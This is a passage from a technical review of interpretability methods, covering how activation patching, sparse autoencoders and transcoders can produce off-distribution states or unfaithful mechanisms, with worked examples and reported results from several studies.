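Comparing the circuits' components alone would not have shown this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports different circuits for copying common and rare words, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs. An auditor who wants to widen a pool should therefore run the circuit on each new variant. The order of the names would be a good variant to try first, since *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2's indirect-object circuits depend heavily on it. All twenty of the worst indirect-object cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, ten for each kind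 of pairing, mention the recipient first.

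## Activation patching: when the test leaves the model's normal states

Every prompt in those circuit tests was an ordinary sentence, but patching may have put the network in a state that no sentence produces. Later layers receive a mixture of activations from two prompts and may respond to it in ways they never respond to normal states. A patching test can therefore be unrealistic even when its inputs are realistic. The same problem arises when a sparse autoencoder or transcoder supplies some of the activations.

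### Why mixtures leave the normal range

There is a simple geometric proof in Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. A patch takes the first neuron's activation from one state and the second neuron's from another. Measured from the centre of the disc, let the two states be $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, which both lie on its edge. The patched state is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

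$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r.$$

This is the worst case. If we pick two states at random from the disc, the patched state is outside the disc about one time in ten.

A box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex region (one without dents) that contains every mixture made by swapping individual activations between its states. Ladner and Althoff's boxes therefore contain every such mixture of their paraphrases' activations. But activations in a real network tend to vary together, so natural states are unlikely to fill a box.

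Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the states of language models:

- Mean-difference patching computes the average activations under two conditions and adds the difference between them to a state.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces a state with its reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activations so that one or a few directions carry a chosen piece of information, such as which of two names came first. It then swaps only that part between two runs.

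Grant and colleagues compared altered states with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, altered states were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They do not conclude that any of these methods gives wrong answers, because some departures from normal states make no difference. Other published experiments are more drastic and multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

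### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from normal states is harmless when it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and a patch adds a change $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

so nothing after that point changes. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs never activate but that can affect the output. The patch may then produce the expected answer for a reason that never applies in normal use.

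Grant and colleagues construct a small example. A state has four numbers, and three units compute

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
\text{unit 2} &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
\text{unit 3} &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and mean-difference patching adds this to the B states:

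| State | $h$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, as an analyst would hope, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero in every natural state.

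As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point of the convex hull of the A states. The sum drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the abnormal state caused the change. The table supports that conclusion, but the check is unreliable because averages of natural states, and other points in their convex hull, can be unnatural too. Here the nearest point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two A states, and the network does not classify it as A either.

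A pernicious patch may also appear to work until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a signal from elsewhere in the network can favour a third class, C. At a signal strength of 1, the first patched state gives the answer C, which no natural state does. Testing the patch only in contexts where the signal is weak would not reveal this.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. If someone claims only that adding a certain vector makes the network answer A, it doesn't matter which units are responsible. But the first patch in the table is not evidence that the network normally uses that vector to recognise class A.

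### The subspace-patching dispute

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an earlier form of the problem, in which a patch changes the state along a single direction. That direction is the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies from prompt to prompt but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not vary. Patching along either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but patching along their sum uses the variation in the first to activate the second.

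Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 but replace the hidden state's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with the one from a run on 5. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third value is still 1, even though the new output makes the patched direction look like the place where the network stores its input.

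Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To choose the right name, the network needs to know whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to look for one direction that carries this information in an MLP layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. The table shows how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the right name, with 100 per cent meaning no preference left, and how often it changed the answer:

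| What they patched | Loss of preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, even though that part had no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

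Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in disconnected directions too, so even a faithful description of what the network stores will have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third hidden value of the toy network, which carries the signal. After they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject that value.

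This counterexample fails because it uses the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally involves scaling it to length 1 first, which makes the output 5. Rescaling therefore closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would widen it. The suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also gives 5 after rescaling, because in such a small network both directions have the same remaining part. The toy network is therefore not evidence for or against the test's reliability. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between faithful and unfaithful directions artificial, because rotating the hidden values can swap the two.

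Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the size of the effect. They regard changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85 per cent in one of their own studies. They also point out that a large loss of preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single direction that removes half of the preference is important.

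Both sides agree that this MLP layer contributes little to the task, so the first two rows of the table are hard to explain if the direction is part of the normal mechanism. Patching the whole layer also replaces the activations along that direction, and slightly strengthens the preference for the right name.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect for factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in". They add that patching one direction has roughly the same effect as a common method of editing a fact in a network's weights. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. The evidence is weaker here because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, as Wu and colleagues object.

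### Planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. A planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot s - b),$$

where $s$ is the state entering a later MLP, $u$ is a direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot s$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers do not change. If a patch pushes the state past $b$, the unit becomes active and can alter the answer.

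The model chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS. After each one, they switched off the planted units and repeated the intervention. They counted a successful patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it then failed.

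They planted four kinds of pathway. Three produce abnormal activity visible in single units. One of these adds new units that are normally silent, another adds extra input to one existing neuron, and the third adds extra input to 64 neurons. The fourth kind spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen then asked which tests could identify patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Several tests measure how far the patched state is from natural states at the same site. Grant and colleagues had proposed another test, which isolates the unusual part of the patched state, adds it to natural states and checks whether the output changes.

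In their own test, Liu and Chen rerun the patched network but clamp every later MLP neuron, layer by layer, to the range found in natural runs with the same answer. They then measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, most of the preference should disappear.

The table gives each test's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

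| Test | Visible in single units | Abnormal only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unusual part to natural states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

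On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. So did local PCA, the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. Patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than patches that worked properly. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, whereas the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the test would not work in general, because scores on the grammar task in the Pythia models were close to 0.5 or slightly above it.

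These results cast doubt on tools that rely on distance at the patched site. For example, the software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance of each patched state. It labels distant states harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large. This check would miss a pathway that a nearby state can activate.

The clamping test's high scores in the first column follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. Clamping a normally inactive planted unit to its natural range amounts to switching it off, which is almost the definition itself. They therefore treat those cases as a sanity check and the second column as the real test. In the second column, plain clamping scored 0.94 on one of the eight combinations of model and task, but no more than 0.70 on the other seven. Projecting first helped in most cases, but the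 score was still only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on the gender task.

DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. On the gender task, when the pathway was visible in single units, it supplied more than half of the preference in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. On the grammar task, that share ranged from 0.2 per cent in one GPT-2 setting to 76 per cent in one Qwen setting. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still changed 8 to 26 per cent of the gender answers, mostly through the pathways. DAS is also a search, and its objective rewards the right answer with no penalty for reaching it from an unnatural state.

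### Rates in unmodified networks

Planted pathways can't show how often patching goes wrong, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the four models without any planted units. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the network's typical preference on a natural prompt. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task, and none were suspicious in Qwen.

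In Pythia 6.9B, the barred version of DAS changed 24 to 33 per cent of answers, depending on the task, when only the learned direction and the single most variable direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes with one direction excluded was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task and 10 of 71 on the gender task were suspicious. All of these came from patches at the last token of the prompt and involved normally active neurons whose activations had left their usual range.

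Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because clamping can disturb later layers and exaggerate the effect. The low rates elsewhere may also be underestimates. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single units, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that were abnormal only in combination. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. So standard patches don't seem to push single neurons far outside their normal range on these tasks, but they might still depend on abnormal combinations or on attention.

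### Keeping patched states normal

Setting a neuron to zero creates an abnormal state if the neuron is never near zero on real prompts, and replacing its value with an average can too, as in the class A example. Values resampled from another prompt, as in the circuit tests above, are ones the network has produced. But the combination of those values with the rest of the network's state may never occur on a real prompt, and the disc proof concerns this kind of mixture.

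Using similar prompts reduces the risk. A patched state differs from the original only in the replaced activations, so it can't be farther from the original than the state that supplied the replacements. Matched prompts usually produce closer states than unmatched ones, which may partly explain why the indirect-object circuit did better on matched pairs.

For DAS, Grant and colleagues tried an extra training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch is supposed to produce a state with certain properties, say "the repeated name came first" and "the sentence mentions a shop", they average natural states that have those properties and call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty on a patched state $\hat h$ is

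$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

which is low when the two are close and point the same way. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with equally good accuracy. The resulting patches also worked better on classes that training had left out.

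Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces all divergence, not specifically the pernicious kind. This is a serious weakness given Liu and Chen's results, in which patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often already close to natural states. The penalty's target is also an average, which may not be a natural state.

Liu and Chen instead penalised abnormal activity in later layers while training DAS on GPT-2. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps only if DAS has a proper mechanism to find.

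A more general approach is to learn what natural states look like. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of two Llama models. To bring an altered state closer to natural ones, they mixed it half and half with random noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps.

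They tested this on steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to push its text towards some topic or trait. Strong steering tends to produce gibberish. In one case, steering a model towards scientific testing made it keep repeating "the determination of the method". With the correction, the text expressed the intended topic or trait more strongly at the same level of fluency.

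The network may produce fluent text without using its normal mechanism, and Luo and colleagues did not test for hidden pathways. Their model also treats each token separately, so it cannot detect when the activations at two neighbouring tokens are incompatible. For an audit, it would be useful to run the correction on Liu and Chen's planted pathways and count how many successes still come from the wrong mechanism.

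### Errors that build up in replacement models

In a replacement model, nobody patches in activations from another prompt, but each transcoder passes on a slightly wrong output. The next layer then receives a state that the original network would not have produced. Let $h$ be the natural state before some layer and $e$ the error that has built up so far. If $M$ is the layer's MLP and $T$ its transcoder, and we leave attention aside, the error after that layer is

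$$e + \big[T(h + e) - T(h)\big] + \big[T(h) - M(h)\big].$$

The first term is the earlier error. The second is the change in the transcoder's output caused by that error in its input, and the third is the transcoder's own error on a natural state. Training on the original network's activations reduces only the third term.

If each of 18 layers adds an error of size 1 in the same direction and enlarges the incoming error by 10 per cent, the final error is about 46, compared with 18 without the enlargement. Errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel, so the total could be much smaller. Attention can also increase the error, because a wrong state can change which tokens a later layer draws information from.

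Luo and colleagues' measurements suggest that surrogates produce unusual states. At the middle layer of Llama 8B, they compared sets of states using the Fréchet distance, which reflects differences in averages and correlations. Two sets of real activations were 2.6 apart. A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were 6.9 from real activations, and states that the diffusion model generated from pure noise were 5.9 from them. Feeding the reconstructions to the rest of the network raised its average loss by 0.20 nats per token, while feeding it real activations that the diffusion model had noised and then denoised raised the loss by 0.05.

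The effect of such errors depends on what the analyst holds fixed. The 18-layer replacement model in the first section matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement after replacing every MLP in a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its method freezes attention patterns and normalisation (the rescaling of states between layers) at the original model's values, so errors cannot spread through them. Its prompts also follow fixed templates, and both the freezing and the templates probably raise the agreement.

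Circuit tracing usually adds correction terms that restore the natural state after every layer, so errors never build up. The resulting exact match is therefore no evidence of how the transcoders would perform together without the corrections.

The corrections can also mislead when someone changes a feature to test its role. Suppose the MLP's output in some direction is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, so the correction is 2. Switching off a feature then lowers the transcoder's output to 6, and the corrected model still adds 2, giving 8. If the corresponding change in the real network would lower the MLP's output to 5, the correction should now be −1.

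Mao and colleagues test their circuits by zeroing the ten most important features or multiplying them by five, and compare the effect with that of changing random features from the same layers. Sparse features are often zero, so zeroing them is a fairly mild change. Multiplying them by five is more likely to push them outside their normal range. The random features control for general damage, but changing them would not necessarily activate the same hidden pathways.

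If a search finds an input on which a replacement model and its network disagree, the auditor can separate the two sources of error by running every transcoder twice, first on the network's own activations and then on the replacement model's. If the errors are small in the first run but large in the second, the disagreement comes mainly from accumulated error. It is still evidence against the replacement model as a surrogate for the whole network, but only weak evidence that any single transcoder misdescribes its layer.

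## The absolute-value transcoder: right outputs, different mechanism

A transcoder can misdescribe its layer even if it makes almost no error on its training data, because it may reach the same outputs by a different computation. Many different sorting algorithms, for example, return the same sorted list. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) defines a transcoder as mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the part of the network it replaces.

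In Olah's view, the danger arose when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only describes what activations contain, so if each of its features has one meaning, it may be awkward to work with but won't mislead researchers. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can be accurate and readable yet compute its outputs differently from the layer. Its outputs may then differ from the layer's on inputs unlike the training data.

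### A stored data point

The layer in Olah's example replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, using two units per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

In the training inputs, some numbers are zero and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns the layer's own units almost exactly. Olah then made 5 per cent of the inputs copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

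$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer activated on $p$. The layer itself treats $p$ like any other input.

The sparsity penalty explains the extra feature. The layer's own mechanism needs three active units to handle $p$, while the stored feature needs only one. Olah found that whether the transcoder stores the point depends on the product of how often the point recurs and how heavy the penalty is. Without repetition or without a penalty, storing the point has no advantage.

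Real networks memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have features for the memorised data. But an analyst who finds such a feature can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the network memorised the data or only the transcoder did.

### A worked example

Take only the first three numbers and assume that none is negative. The layer then returns its input unchanged. Suppose the transcoder's output for the first number is

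$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

and likewise for the other two. The second term is the stored feature, $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$, and it acts alone at every positive multiple of $p$.

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| $p$ = (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0.9$p$ | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
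| (0.8, 0.3, 0) | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 1.5$p$ | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |

The transcoder is exact at $p$ and whenever at most one number is above zero. If each number is above zero 5 per cent of the time, two or more are above zero together in only about 0.7 per cent of the inputs that aren't copies of $p$. The transcoder would therefore look excellent on average over ordinary data. But a search within the data range would find the input in the fourth row, or one on which the transcoder does worse.

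The last row lies outside the data range, because no training input contains a number above 1. It is still evidence about what happens at $p$, because the layer's mechanism doesn't depend on the range, so a transcoder with the same mechanism would also be right at $1.5p$. A small error there would not be enough to show a different mechanism, since a transcoder with the right mechanism but weights 1 per cent too large would give 1.515 instead of 1.5. An output of 2.5 shows that the transcoder's response rises three times as fast as the layer's, because it adds all three numbers together before producing each output.

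### Jacobian matching

Comparing slopes at $p$ reveals the same fault without leaving the data. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. At $p$, the two Jacobians in the worked example are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

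Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Here that difference is 6, from the six entries that should be zero. Computing the full tables for a large layer would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|_2^2.$$

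If the entries of $v$ are 1 or −1 at random, the squared difference is 12 when they all have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is therefore 6, as it should be.

In Olah's toy model, this penalty removed the stored feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah describes two limits:

- A transcoder can cheat with features that have large weights but are barely active. They supply the right slopes and add little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to a plain count of active features makes this harder.
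- A perfect match may be undesirable. Networks seem to spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If one feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A readable surrogate should leave out the weak ones.

Matching the whole Jacobian would probably create a third difficulty, because the transcoder would also have to copy the leftover random slopes that Melamed and colleagues found in directions where the data never vary.

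Olah asks readers to treat the note like early results a colleague presents at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all of its claims. The example proves that a transcoder can be unfaithful in this way, but it doesn't show how often real transcoders store data points.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and real networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the Jacobians are identical up to scale. The worked example scores 0.58 at $p$. In an 18-layer language model, transcoders seemed to become less faithful by this measure as they grew larger. Their faithfulness is also limited because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian (the number of independent directions it can respond to) can't exceed the number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that worked like entries in a table of sums,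 such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Other research suggests that networks add numbers geometrically, so the table may give the right sums without reflecting how the network computes them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of it from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features together scored only about 0.05 and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. A transcoder with a million features shared only about 22,000 of them with its retrained version. The low scores don't prove that the other features are false, because Olah's second point implies that even a good transcoder should score below 1. But a feature that contributes almost nothing to the slopes and disappears on retraining is poor evidence of how the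 layer works.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a result more favourable to transcoders, from a test network whose true features are known. The output directions of a transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true directions, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. So transcoders may still be better than sparse autoencoders at finding real features, even if they also learn false ones.

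### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Olah points out that ordinary transcoders have some protection against learning false mechanisms. Each must reproduce a single step of the network's computation, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders have less protection, because their features can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that these transcoders can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps.

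The demonstration uses a small hand-built network. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1 for true and −1 for false, and it works out whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Four neurons in the first layer test the pairs:

$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\
g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).
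\end{aligned}$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them into the answer, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had four first-layer features, one for each combination that makes the answer true, and these wrote the answer directly. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network looks up the answer in one step. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered the network's second step.

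The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. In a common version, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, one per layer, would add 4.

Evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers.

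The two tools also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also activated on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control prompts. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The licence appears in a great many software projects, and such repetition could also lead a transcoder to store a data point. The researchers acknowledge that the memorisation account could still be correct.

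In preliminary results from two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original network.

### Agreement on every input

One reader of the cross-layer study asked for an input on which the two models give different outputs. Such an input should be easy to find, because the hand-built network accepts any numbers. For example, suppose a simplified lookup table has four features like $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, each of which outputs 1 for one true combination and 0 for the other 15 inputs. When $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network's neuron $e$ is 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so the network outputs 1, or true. All four lookup features are 0, so the table outputs false.

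The number 1.5 isn't a truth value, so this input has no meaning in the original task. It still exposes the missing step, because the network's second layer can't distinguish one strong signal from two ordinary ones.

The same reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. Lange, who co-wrote the study, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. They would agree on every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

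Checking every possible input for disagreement may therefore not show which mechanism a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied small networks that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, a task with only four possible input combinations. The paper counted 56 logical formulas that give the right answer on all four. It also tested two candidate algorithms against the activations of one small network and found 159 perfect ways to map an algorithm onto the activations, with at least one for each algorithm.

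Which standard is right depends on what the surrogate is for. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can accept the lookup table wherever it agrees with the network. Someone who wants to know whether a model really works through a problem, or who plans to edit one of its steps, needs a surrogate that uses the network's mechanism. A disagreement shows that the mechanisms differ, but a surrogate can also match the network's outputs while computing them differently.

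Intervening on the network can reveal a difference in mechanism that comparing outputs would miss. Deleting the second-layer neuron $i$ removes the network's answer, although the cross-layer transcoder has no active feature in that layer. In real networks, the changed state must also stay within the range that later layers normally receive.

### Simplified transformers on brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) used inputs that were new to the network but still meaningful, whereas the inputs in these toy models can seem artificial. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

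To make a surrogate, Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which finds the latest unmatched bracket. Attention scores each earlier position by comparing its list of numbers with a list for the current position. They kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most across the training strings. In another version, they left the lists unchanged but put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

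With only four directions, the surrogate matched the network's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets from the training data. The network was also almost perfect on new patterns, but the surrogate often gave different answers on them. Someone who studied only the surrogate would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

The second version made the opposite error. It matched the network well on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the network on strings nested more deeply than those in training, which the network got right about 75 per cent of the time. This error is more dangerous for a safety claim because the surrogate gives right answers on inputs where the network fails.

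Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. On average, the surrogates agreed with the network less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when they simplified a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. Agreement on repeated words then fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

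The likely cause is that the directions with the most variance capture only coarse information. In the bracket task, one of them encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often sufficient on familiar strings. The surrogate in the first section's worked example had the same flaw, since it dropped an input that hardly varied but strongly affected the output.

### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders under distribution shift

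A distribution shift is a change in the kind of input a model receives. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that a shift changes which directions the network's activations mainly use, while transcoders and sparse autoencoders still write in the directions that mattered during training. The researchers call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap. In a toy network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew steadily as the shift became more severe.

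They then tested language models on web text newer than the models, on company financial filings, and on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. Their repair collects about 2,000 activations from the new text, rotates the surrogate's output directions towards the ones now in use, and refits them. It takes under three seconds for either of the models below. The table shows how much a model's average loss per token changed when a transcoder's output replaced the real one:

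| Text | GPT-2 small, before repair | After | Pythia 1.4B, before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer web text | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Financial filings | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Misleading prompts | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The errors are small even before the repair, and the comparison covers only shifted text, so it doesn't show how much of the error the shift caused. The faithfulness gap is also unreliable by itself. On the misleading prompts, rotating GPT-2's transcoder without refitting it reduced the gap from 7.6 to zero, but it also reduced the effect of removing the transcoder's most important features on the model's prediction, from 0.74 to 0.44 on the paper's scale.

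The repair also doesn't change when each feature activates. If a transcoder had stored a data point, the feature for that point would still activate on it, and only its output might change. A lower loss after the repair is therefore not evidence of a more faithful mechanism.

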